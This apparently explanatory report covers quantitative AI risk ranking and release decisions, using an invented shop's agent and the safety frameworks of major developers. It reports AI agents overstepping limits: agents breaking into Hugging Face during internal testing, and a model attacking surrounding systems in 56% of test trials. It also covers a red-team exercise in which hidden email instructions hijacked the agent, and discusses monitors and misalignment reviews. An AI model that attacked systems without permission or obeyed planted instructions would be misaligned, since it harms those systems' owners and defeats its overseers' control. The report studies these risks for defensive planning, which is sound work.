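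Vaguely defined bands are another problem. In the car industry's safety standard, one band covers situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year", and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. Something that happens six times a year could go in either. Krisper points out that moving one borderline score can halve the effort a manufacturer must put into development, which gives the manufacturer a reason to argue for the lower band.

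A grid is still a quick way to sort a hundred findings into those that need a proper estimate and those that can wait. It should use bands with numerical limits, and nobody should rely on it to rank risks that are close together.

### Multiplying frequency, probability and harm

A better estimate comes from a formula:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

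For an accident, every conversation counts as an attempt, and "success" means the failure happens. Expected harm is an average over a long period. B costs the shop nothing in most months and $300,000 in one.

The shop uses different evidence for different parts of the formula. It gets the rate for A from complaints and a sample of conversations. For B, it estimates the number of attacks from security firms' warnings and the cost from breaches at other retailers, while the 2% is the engineers' guess. Product engineers estimated the rate for C after checking the agent's answers against the manuals. For D, the agent never deleted a protected record in a replay test of 100,000 conversations, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000.

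| Scenario | Attempts a month | Probability | Harm per case | Expected harm a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong refund terms | 2,000,000 conversations | 1 in 1,000 | $20 | $40,000 |
| B: theft of records | 10 attacks | 2% | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| C: unsafe advice | 2,000,000 conversations | 1 in 1,000,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| D: deleted records | 2,000,000 conversations | At most 3 in 100,000 | $5,000 | At most $300,000 |

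Among the four risks rated Medium, C now ranks above B, and B above A. D could rank anywhere from first to last, because its true figure lies between zero and $300,000.

These results are less exact than they look. If 20 thieves a month attacked the shop instead of ten, B would rise to $120,000 and overtake C, and the shop's information about thieves is probably not good enough to rule that out. The ranking also doesn't show whether the shop can accept any of these losses.

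### When a red-team result changes the order

The shop then asks a red team to attempt Scenario B. The testers send 100 emails with hidden instructions, and 30 succeed. If real attackers succeeded as often, the expected harm would be 10 × 30% × $300,000 = $900,000 a month. B would move from third place to first, above even the upper limit for D.

Chance explains little of the gap between 2% and 30%. With 30 successes in 100 tries, the testers' true success rate is probably between about 21% and 40%. The larger doubt is whether thieves would do as well as the testers. The testers may have known which tools the agent has and how the shop words its instructions. Many of the 30 successes may be small variations on one email. The test copy may lack the spam filter that real emails have to pass. The testers may also have counted a success whenever the agent obeyed, whereas the $300,000 figure is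 based on thieves getting away with a large number of records.

The testers' rate could also be too low, because thieves can keep trying for months and sell each other the wording that works. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that more attackers can also be expected to try when success becomes more likely, although their model leaves this out. An analyst who changes only the middle term of the formula may therefore underestimate the increase.

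*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, security and risk. It concludes that test results do not translate neatly into the quantities needed to estimate risk, because testers use controlled and simplified conditions while real attackers adapt.

The shop can rank B without knowing the exact rate, because it can work out the rate at which the order changes. B overtakes C when attackers succeed more than 3.3% of the time, and it overtakes the limit for D at 10%. Thieves need to do only about a ninth as well as the testers for B to belong above C, which seems likely enough to move B up now. The shop should record both figures, $60,000 and $900,000, with the reason for each, so that nobody later mistakes either for a measurement.

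### Why D needs more testing

The $300,000 figure for D is the highest the evidence allows. If the shop treats it as an estimate, it may spend heavily on a problem that hardly exists. If it treats the clean replay test as proof of safety, it may ignore the largest risk on the list. Testing is the cheapest way to find out how large the risk is.

Replaying more conversations would be a slow way to lower the limit for D. The shop would need 300,000 replays without a failure to bring it down to $100,000, level with C. D happens only in long jobs, and almost none of the replayed conversations are long jobs. If staff give the agent 200 long jobs a month, that is one conversation in 10,000, so the replay test contained only about ten. Ten jobs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of roughly 30%, or 60 cases a month, and the limit is based on that figure.

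Instead, the shop could try to settle D's rank by running 300 jobs of realistic length on a copy of its database. If the agent deleted nothing it should have kept, the limit would fall to 1% of jobs, or two cases and $10,000 a month, and D would drop to the bottom of the list. If it wrongly deleted something in 60 of the 300 jobs, the shop should expect about 40 cases and $200,000 a month, twice as much as C.

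Murray, Barrett and colleagues recommend prioritising the experiments that would most reduce uncertainty about a risk. A developer can find these by changing one estimate at a time and checking whether the ranking changes. Doubling the rate for A would still leave it below C, so a more precise figure would be of little use.

### SaferAI's six steps

The shop could count most of its failures, or test for them. Developers have much less to count when the harm is a large cyberattack or a biological weapon. SaferAI, an organisation that researches AI risk management, published a method for such cases in December 2025, and it has six steps:

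1. Choose a small set of scenarios to represent the whole field. Each combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate the four factors for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose measurements of AI ability that bear on each factor, such as scores on hacking tests.
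5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

The first two factors together make up the "attempts" in the shop's formula. Separating them helps because AI can affect them differently, by drawing in new attackers or by letting existing ones work faster.

The third step lets an analyst separate the harm that AI adds from the harm that would have happened anyway. The estimates come from past attacks, and a specialist reviews them. To check that reviewers were paying attention, Murray, Barrett and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one specialist, along with the supporting reasons. The specialist objected to all three, which is encouraging, although they tested only one person.

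The fifth step relies on expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting people's judgements that reduces common biases. Experts answer alone, discuss their answers as a group, then answer again, and the analyst combines the second set of answers. For each question they give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. The questions take the form "if this is the hardest task that the AI can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to it to succeed at this step?" One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

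The sixth step turns these ranges into a range for the total. The shop can do the same for Scenario B. Suppose its analyst is 90% sure of each range: 5 to 40 attacks a month, a success rate of 1% to 30%, and harm of $100,000 to $1 million per successful attack. Multiplying the three lowest values gives $5,000 a month, and multiplying the three highest gives $12 million. Both totals are very unlikely, because all three factors would have to be at their lowest or highest values at once.

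A simulation draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the three and repeats this thousands of times. If the factors are independent and values near the middle of each range (on a logarithmic scale) are the most likely, nine in ten results for B fall between about $25,000 and $2.4 million. The median result is about $245,000, but the average is about $650,000 because a few very high results raise it. Reporting only the median would understate the expected harm by more than half.

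Each run of SaferAI's simulation draws all its values from the answers of one expert, chosen at random. If that expert is pessimistic about every factor, the whole run is pessimistic, so the final range reflects the disagreement between experts.

### Applying the method to cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It measures harm in dollars a year and represents AI ability with two public tests: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, in which a model must find, exploit or repair real software flaws.

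The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine answered questions in two rounds with a discussion in between. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which alone required about 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

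The estimated risk was higher with the AI models of autumn 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. It fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also gave narrower ranges than the researchers used for the world without AI, which pulled the averages down. The two decreases may therefore be due as much to the method as to any effect of AI on attackers.

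The researchers kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably, so a high count was likely, and "seven of nine" is not an estimate of the share of all cyberattacks that AI makes worse. They also assumed that attackers could use the AI without any working safeguards and that defenders did not respond. To apply the estimates to its own model, a developer would have to add a factor for how often attackers get past its safeguards. The estimates are also a year old, and AI's hacking ability has improved quickly since. The researchers did model an AI that could solve every task in both tests, and its estimated risk was well above that of the 2025 models.

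The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas a guess about the number of attackers has no upper limit. They also disagreed more about quantities as the questions moved to more capable AI. Some answers were odd. One expert estimated a third as many attackers with AI as without it, apparently having overlooked the starting value, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

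The simulated experts came close to the human ones on probabilities, with an average difference of less than 6%, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was in some cases more than ten times as large. The estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore also be too low.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think the results can help with comparisons, such as deciding which risk to address first. That is reasonable if the errors are similar in every scenario, because an error that halves all nine figures leaves their order unchanged. It is less safe if the simulated experts understand phishing better than sabotage, and we can't rule that out because human experts checked only one scenario in full.

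### What expected harm leaves out

A risk with a modest average harm can include a disaster. The 2,000 small refund losses in Scenario A cost $40,000 a month. A one-in-25,000 chance each month of a $1 billion disaster has the same expected harm, but the shop could repay the refunds and could not make up for the disaster. Scenario C may also include a rare disaster. Suppose that of every 200 customers who get bad advice about a product, 199 come to no harm and one has a fire that costs $10 million. The average is $50,000 a case, as in the table, but at two cases a month the shop should expect such a fire about every eight years, and someone may die in it.

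Expert rankings can hide the same difference. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate the severity of 24 AI risks over the next five years on a scale from 1 to 5. False or misleading information and dangerous AI capabilities had nearly the same average rating, at 3.44 and 3.49. But the experts put the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, at 12.8% for the first and 21.5% for the second.

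SaferAI's method has a related weakness. The experts describe their uncertainty about the average harm, so the results probably understate risks where rare disasters account for much of the total harm. The researchers recommend estimating the disasters separately. Alongside each risk's average, a developer can record the worst plausible case and the chance that the loss exceeds a set amount. The developer should also note whether the harm can be undone. The shop can restore deleted accounts if staff notice in time, but it can't get customer records back once a thief has them.

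The formula also ignores who bears the loss. When the agent gives a customer the wrong refund deadline, the customer loses $20 and the shop keeps it. If the shop counted only its own costs, Scenario A would look like a small profit. In Scenario C, the people hurt may be neighbours. Saeri and colleagues found this pattern across AI risks in general, with their experts judging AI users and the wider public to be the most exposed, but assigning most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to governments, regulators, standards bodies and developers of general-purpose AI. A developer ranking its own risks should count everyone's losses and record who bears them.

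A ranking describes risks at one moment, but they grow at different speeds. If the number of thieves attacking the shop doubled every month, Scenario B would rise from $60,000 to $480,000 in three months, even at the engineers' original guess of 2%. Scenario A can't grow much faster than the number of customers. A fast-growing risk should rank higher than its current figure suggests, especially if the fix will take months.

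Finally, some problems are much easier to fix than others. Suppose one engineer could correct the refund policy in a day and prevent $40,000 of harm a month. Giving the agent the manual for every product might take 60 days and prevent $80,000 of the $100,000 of monthly harm from C. Each day of work prevents $40,000 a month in the first case and about $1,300 in the second. The shop should do the refund job first, although A is at the bottom of the list, but it shouldn't keep putting off C to do easy jobs.

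Some methods fold considerations like these into a single score. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose one that starts from likelihood and impact, then adjusts the result for context, governance, technical exposure, the place of use and residual risk. The method sorts AI failures into 29 groups drawn from more than 1,200 recorded incidents. A single score is convenient for a dashboard, but someone has to choose the weights, and a reader who sees only the final number can't tell whether a risk ranks high because it is common, severe or badly managed. Separate columns make the reasons visible:

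| Place | Scenario | Expected harm a month | Who loses | Can anyone undo it? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | $60,000 to $900,000, possibly growing | Customers and the shop | No | Restrict where the agent can send records |
| 2 | C | $100,000, with a rare disaster | Customers and neighbours | Not an injury | Start adding manuals, beginning with dangerous products |
| 3 | D | Zero to $300,000 | The shop and customers with open orders | Only if staff notice in time | Test 300 long jobs |
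| 4 | A | $40,000 | Customers | Yes, by repaying them | Correct the policy text this week |

The shop ranked C above D, even though D's upper limit is three times as high, because C can kill someone and the shop already knows that it happens. Another team could reasonably disagree, and could use the table to find exactly what it disagreed with.

### The case for numbers and the case for structured judgement

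People who favour numerical estimates argue that these can be checked against later data. If an analyst predicts that AI will increase the damage from some type of attack tenfold and yearly losses stay flat, colleagues know that they have to review the estimate, whereas no later figure can contradict a prediction that damage will increase "significantly". Numbers also show where people disagree, since two engineers may both rate a risk Medium while one has 1% in mind and the other 20%. Murray, Barrett and colleagues add that numbers allow comparison with risks in other fields, and that nuclear power and aviation moved from descriptions to numerical estimates over decades.

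The main counterargument is that nobody can yet check estimates of the worst AI risks against real events. An insurer can check a flood model against records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI safety teams worry about have not happened. As Jackson and colleagues put it, validating a risk model requires checking it against outcomes, and these models exist to prevent those outcomes.

More detail can make this worse. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might influence each other, and a model with ten factors has 45. Most analysts assume that none of them do. The workshop's participants thought this assumption was rarely justified, since an AI that helps write malicious software probably also helps hide it. They worried that a very detailed model built on weak evidence would give people a false sense of accuracy. Analysts also model only the scenarios they choose, so their totals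 may be a lower bound on the risk. That matters little when a developer is deciding what to fix first, but it seriously weakens an argument that a product is safe.

Some harms can't be meaningfully quantified. Ziosi and colleagues give discrimination and human rights violations as examples. If the shop's agent were less patient with customers who write poor English, the shop could count how often it happened, but any dollar figure for the harm would be arbitrary.

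Structured judgement is the alternative for such cases. Experts rate risks on a scale with written definitions, give their reasons, see one another's anonymised answers and rate again. Saeri and colleagues used this method over three rounds. Their scale defined the levels for several kinds of harm, so that raters could compare deaths with financial losses or damage to democracy. In their summary of the scale, however, a "severe" loss ends at $10 billion and a "catastrophic" one starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no obvious place.

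In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments added no new AI-specific measures. Forecasting tournaments put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, although they set a much higher bar, in one case 800 million deaths instead of one million. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies. The form of the question also affected the ranking. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came 20th when specialists rated severity, but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most.

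The two approaches are easy to combine. Developers should use numbers for failures they can count or test, such as A and D, because evidence can correct those numbers. For attacks such as B, it is more honest to give a range, and the point at which the ranking changes, than a single figure. Unprecedented disasters and harms that are hard to quantify should go on a separate list, with a written judgement for each, so that a low expected harm can't push them to the bottom.

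Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different figures for yearly damage and still rank the possible fixes in the same order. For a developer choosing what to do next, that shared ranking may be more useful than an accurate total.

### Recording disagreement

Suppose three of the shop's staff estimate how often real thieves would succeed with Scenario B, and they answer 1%, 3% and 25%. The average is about 10%, which none of them believes, and it gives an expected harm of $290,000 a month. The middle answer gives $90,000. If the shop records only one of these figures, readers won't see that one colleague thinks B is the worst problem on the list and another thinks it is the least important.

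A useful record starts with the answer each person should write down before any discussion, so that people don't simply adopt a senior colleague's view. It then lists the final answers, the reasons for any change, and where each answer would place the risk in the ranking. At 1%, B comes last, at 3% it comes just below C, and at 25% it comes first. If every answer had put B in the same place, the shop could have left the disagreement unresolved.

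The record should also explain why the estimates differ. The person who says 25% may expect thieves to copy published attacks, while the person who says 1% may be relying on the spam filter. Those are claims about facts, and the shop can test the filter claim by sending the red team's emails through the real filter. Other disagreements are about values, such as how many lost refunds are as bad as one burn. More testing won't settle those, so the record should name the person who decided and give their reason.

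Teams also need a rule for deciding when they agree. Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus only when 90% of the experts were within one point of the median answer. The experts reached a consensus on 81% of the groups they rated "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, but on only 14% of those they rated "moderately vulnerable". A "moderate" rating may therefore mean that people agree the risk is moderate, or that some think it serious and others trivial, and a developer that records only the average cannot tell which.

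A language model can easily add more estimates, and Jackson and colleagues report strong interest in this because few experts understand both AI and a field such as biology. They also warn that it is circular to have a model estimate the danger from systems built like itself. A model's estimates should be recorded separately from people's, so that readers can see whether the two agreed or the model's were only more numerous.

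Every entry needs a date and a plan for checking it. If thieves attack the shop 60 times over the next six months and succeed twice, staff can compare that rate of about 3% with the three original answers. Two successes are too few to settle which answer is right, but they are strong evidence against 25%. The next time the shop ranks a similar attack, it will know whose reasoning to question first.

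## Deciding on safeguards and release

Ranking the risks doesn't show whether a product is safe enough to release, so the developer also has to choose safeguards, estimate the risk that remains with them in place, and compare it with a limit.

### From a ranked list to a decision

Somebody should write the limit down before the estimates arrive, because people who want to launch tend to find whatever risk remains acceptable. Suppose the invented appliance shop decided at the start of the year that no irreversible harm to customers may exceed an expected $20,000 a month. Scenario B, the theft of customer records through hidden text, stands at $60,000 to $900,000. The shop has to reduce it or switch the feature off, and it has five kinds of safeguard to choose from:

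- change the model, for instance by training it to ignore commands inside emails
- filter what reaches the model or leaves it, for instance by stripping out hidden text
- limit access, meaning who may use the agent or what the agent may do
- monitor the agent's work and stop suspicious actions
- prepare a response, so that any harm ends sooner

The shop first retrains the model and adds a filter, then tests each separately against the 30 emails (out of 100) that fooled the agent in the red-team exercise. The filter alone stops 24 of them, and the retrained model alone resists 15. If the safeguards fail independently, half of the six emails that pass the filter will also fool the model, so three will succeed. But an email strange enough to pass the filter may also be strange enough to fool the model, in which case all six will succeed. Expected harm is $90,000 a month with three successes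 (10 attacks × 3% × $300,000) and $180,000 with six. Testing both safeguards together would show how many emails succeed, but both figures are far over the limit.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others still help. Layering works to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons.

Next the shop lets the agent send records only to the address on file for each account. Testers send 300 new emails and none succeeds. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, or $30,000 a month. The shop would need 450 attempts without a success to lower the upper estimate to $20,000, and a thief who adapts could still do better than the testers.

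Making each theft smaller is easier. The $300,000 figure is based on a thief getting the records of 3,000 customers, at $100 each. If the software let the agent open only one account per email, a successful email would cost $100. Even at the red team's 30% success rate, ten attacks a month would then cost $300, and thieves would have to send more than 660 emails a month to exceed the limit. A simple alarm for unusual numbers of lookups could detect that many. With both safeguards in place, the shop would no longer need to know precisely how easily its model can be fooled.

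Once it has an estimate of what remains, a developer has more choices than yes or no.

| Decision | When it fits | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Residual risk is under the limit, and the evidence is good enough to show it | Refund answers, once someone has corrected the policy text |
| Stage | The estimate is under the limit but rests mostly on tests | Account lookups under the new rules, for 5% of customers at first |
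| Restrict | Only some uses or users exceed the limit | Product advice, except on heaters and other dangerous products, which goes to staff |
| Hold | The risk is over the limit or unknown, and no safeguard is ready | Weekend jobs, until the shop has tested 300 long ones |
| Withdraw | New evidence puts a released feature over the limit | Account lookups, if customers receive strangers' details again |

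A developer that publishes its model's weights can't recall the copies, so it needs better evidence before release than one that runs the model on its own servers.

### Limits on risk and capability thresholds

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours applies to the outcome, so engineers can meet it with a stronger part, a spare part or a better warning light. If a system only just met the limit, a fleet flying 100 million hours a year would have one such failure every ten years on average.

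Developers of the most advanced AI models mostly use capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three risk areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. OpenAI can test for this before release without estimating how many people would try. The company must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

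A capability threshold does not limit risk by itself, because the risk also depends on a model's safeguards and on who can use it. The developer still has to decide whether the safeguards are enough, and the published policies describe that standard in qualitative terms. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition specifies how severe the harm is but not how likely it may be. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) asks for an "acceptable level" of residual risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely.

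*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance. That seems right, and it applies to the other two companies as well. But a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe would not help much while nobody can measure that probability.

OpenAI's framework requires staff to choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and to set a minimum result. A developer could publish such minimums in advance, for example that skilled testers must need at least 200 hours to find a reusable jailbreak. Outsiders could then check whether the developer had met them, though this would not show how many people will be harmed.

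Thresholds can be difficult to define, too. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of automation. The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at double the normal rate. If normal progress multiplies effective computing power by nine in a year, double the rate would multiply it by 81 in a year. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it clarified that a steady overall pace would not count, even if AI were all that kept progress from slowing. Anthropic publishes a log of such changes, and a reviewer should compare their dates with the dates on which new models approached the threshold.

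When tests can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, it is safer to assume that it has. OpenAI's governance document for regulators describes the company doing this when it had no direct evidence of a crossing.

#### Comparing oneself with competitors

All three companies allow themselves to consider other developers' models. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing a model adds little risk if a public model is already as capable and has few protections. Anthropic adds that if a careful developer stops while others continue, it loses its ability to do safety research and lets the least careful companies set the pace.

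The problem with this argument is that several developers can use it at once, each taking the others' models as given. Developers also know little about how well their competitors' safeguards work. The companies differ in how much they require before using the argument. OpenAI must confirm that another developer has released a comparable model without comparable safeguards, judge that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other company. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Google DeepMind lists competitors' models as one factor among several and has no special procedure for considering them.

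OpenAI's public announcement is the most useful of these conditions for outsiders because it gives them something to check. OpenAI's last condition is weaker than it looks, because standards can still fall a long way if every company stays only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

### How the three frameworks work

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and was supplemented by the document for regulators in May 2026. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework appeared in April 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's took effect on 8 July 2026. All three frameworks list evidence of the kinds used to rank risks, but some list more than others.

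| Source of evidence | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat models | One for each risk area it tracks | Scenarios for each risk area | Every risk report must set them out |
| Red teaming | Experts attack both models and safeguards | Tests of safeguards | Continual attacks on its jailbreak defences, with bug bounties |
| Feedback and usage data | Monitoring after release, with user reports as a way to spot incidents | Monitoring after release | Intelligence about misuse |
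| Incidents | Investigations of serious incidents | Incidents in its risk areas, and how often similar events have happened | Lapses in its own safeguards |
| Outside research | Studies, experts, industry bodies and governments | Studies and outside tests | Outside tests and reviewers |

Customer complaints play almost no part, because the frameworks deal with disasters. OpenAI's framework would probably not have stopped the sycophantic GPT-4o update, since flattery is not among the risks it tracks. A developer needs a second process for common, less extreme harms, with its own limits and the power to stop a launch.

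The bigger differences concern people and timing.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company | Internal and external experts | In-house specialists, with comments from other staff and usually from outsiders |
| Who decides | The company's leadership | "The appropriate governance function" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
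| Who oversees | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Unnamed governance bodies | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| What triggers a new assessment | A new frontier model, a much more capable agent (even one for internal use), or a major change in how people can use an existing model | The first outside release of a new frontier model, or a later version whose new abilities could undermine the earlier case for accepting its risks | Three to six months since the last report, a much more capable public release, or an internal model that poses much greater risks |

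An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new version's added thresholds for harms that fall short of severe, but calls its governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement. In that section, which is one paragraph long, Google DeepMind describes responsibilities as "clearly defined" without listing any. The company may have good internal rules, but readers can't tell whose approval a release needs.

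Anthropic's fixed schedule can catch a gradual decline in safeguards, such as a filter that someone turned off months ago, whereas a review triggered by a new model will miss it. OpenAI has added a similar check for its most capable models where the EU's rules apply. Every six months it decides whether to update its report on each model, and a serious incident can also prompt an update. It makes exceptions, for example when it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company that releases models quickly could use that exception often.

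Internal use is another gap. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model to outsiders, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for its own staff. It does assess high-risk internal use for the danger that a model will act against its developer's wishes. OpenAI's agents were still in internal testing when they broke into Hugging Face, so assessing internal use for this danger matters at least as much as any review before launch.

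Anthropic has changed its policy the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when it has strong evidence that all such competitors can show they have contained the risk, in which case it must do the same. In other cases, Anthropic will "strongly consider" pausing.

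The old promise was easier to check and would have been harder for Anthropic to keep. Anthropic says it dropped the promise because pausing alone might leave the world less safe, which is plausible but depends on what competitors would do during the pause. Neither of the new conditions is likely to apply often, because a company seldom has clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased models.

### OpenAI's release of Astra

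GPT-6 Astra is a good test of how a framework holds up under pressure because it was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to publicly slow a model because of its hacking ability.

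The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that many training and testing jobs were still waiting and the largest planned training run was on hold. OpenAI restarted that run ten days later. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

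The evidence about Astra's abilities was strong. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then watched it escape a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the computer.

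When deciding on safeguards, OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause severe harm. A criminal could use it, or it could attack something without permission. To test the second, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the hacking test that preceded the Hugging Face break-in, along with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of trials and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

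This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol, but weaker evidence that Astra is safe enough, because it is more capable than Sol and could do more damage if it misbehaved. OpenAI's announcement also gives the results of the hacking trials without the number of trials, so readers can't apply the rule of three. OpenAI also openly accepted the risk that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's.

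Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got GPT-6 Astra first, with paying customers to follow within days. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this limit would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing security weaknesses. The monitors use roughly 20% as much computing power as the work they watch, and can interrupt harmless tasks.

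The order of events deserves more scrutiny than the decision itself. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, it was still planning the update, though Astra had possibly reached that level. OpenAI therefore seems to have written much of the Critical standard while it had a model waiting to meet it. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework first, and it had been strengthening its defences against hacking requests with each release since February. Even so, people will find it hard to set a standard that a waiting model fails.

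OpenAI has since held a model back for longer. In November it announced that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards, and that every model now needs a safety review before internal use and another before release. It also began to require safety cases, which are structured written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Anthropic's restricted release and its pause

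Anthropic faced a similar choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and released it only to selected defenders, citing a leap in hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell whether it was much better at finding them. This supports some restriction, since exploiting flaws is the more dangerous skill, but it does not show how long the restriction should have lasted.

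In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This is a clever restriction because a customer whose harmless request looks suspicious still gets an answer, though a worse one. But it depends on recognising dangerous requests, which jailbreaks undermine.

The two months between the releases gave defenders a head start and gave Anthropic time to build the filters. A restricted release is easier to justify when the developer uses it to prepare for a wider one.

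In November Anthropic slowed down more broadly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though smaller experiments continued. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Amodei did not cite any incident as the reason for these measures.

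The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could be well off, but it fits with other research continuing during the delay.

The delay may still have been worthwhile, since its stated purpose was better security and alignment, and six weeks of work on these could be valuable whether or not it changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. But Anthropic has to show what it achieved in that time. A reviewer should ask for the list of things it planned to finish before restarting and check whether it restarted because they were done or because January had come.

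### What outsiders found

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI low marks for risk modelling, the work of tracing how a capability could lead to harm and how likely that is. In its document for regulators, OpenAI partly answers this criticism and the same evaluation's complaint about finding new kinds of risk. It describes "structured processes" for finding risks and writes that it estimates the severity and probability of three of its four categories of harm. It does not publish the estimates or explain how it makes them, so the criticism of its risk modelling still has force. These ratings measure what a company has written down, so a company could score badly despite doing careful work, or score well while ignoring its own policy.

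METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against human wishes was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

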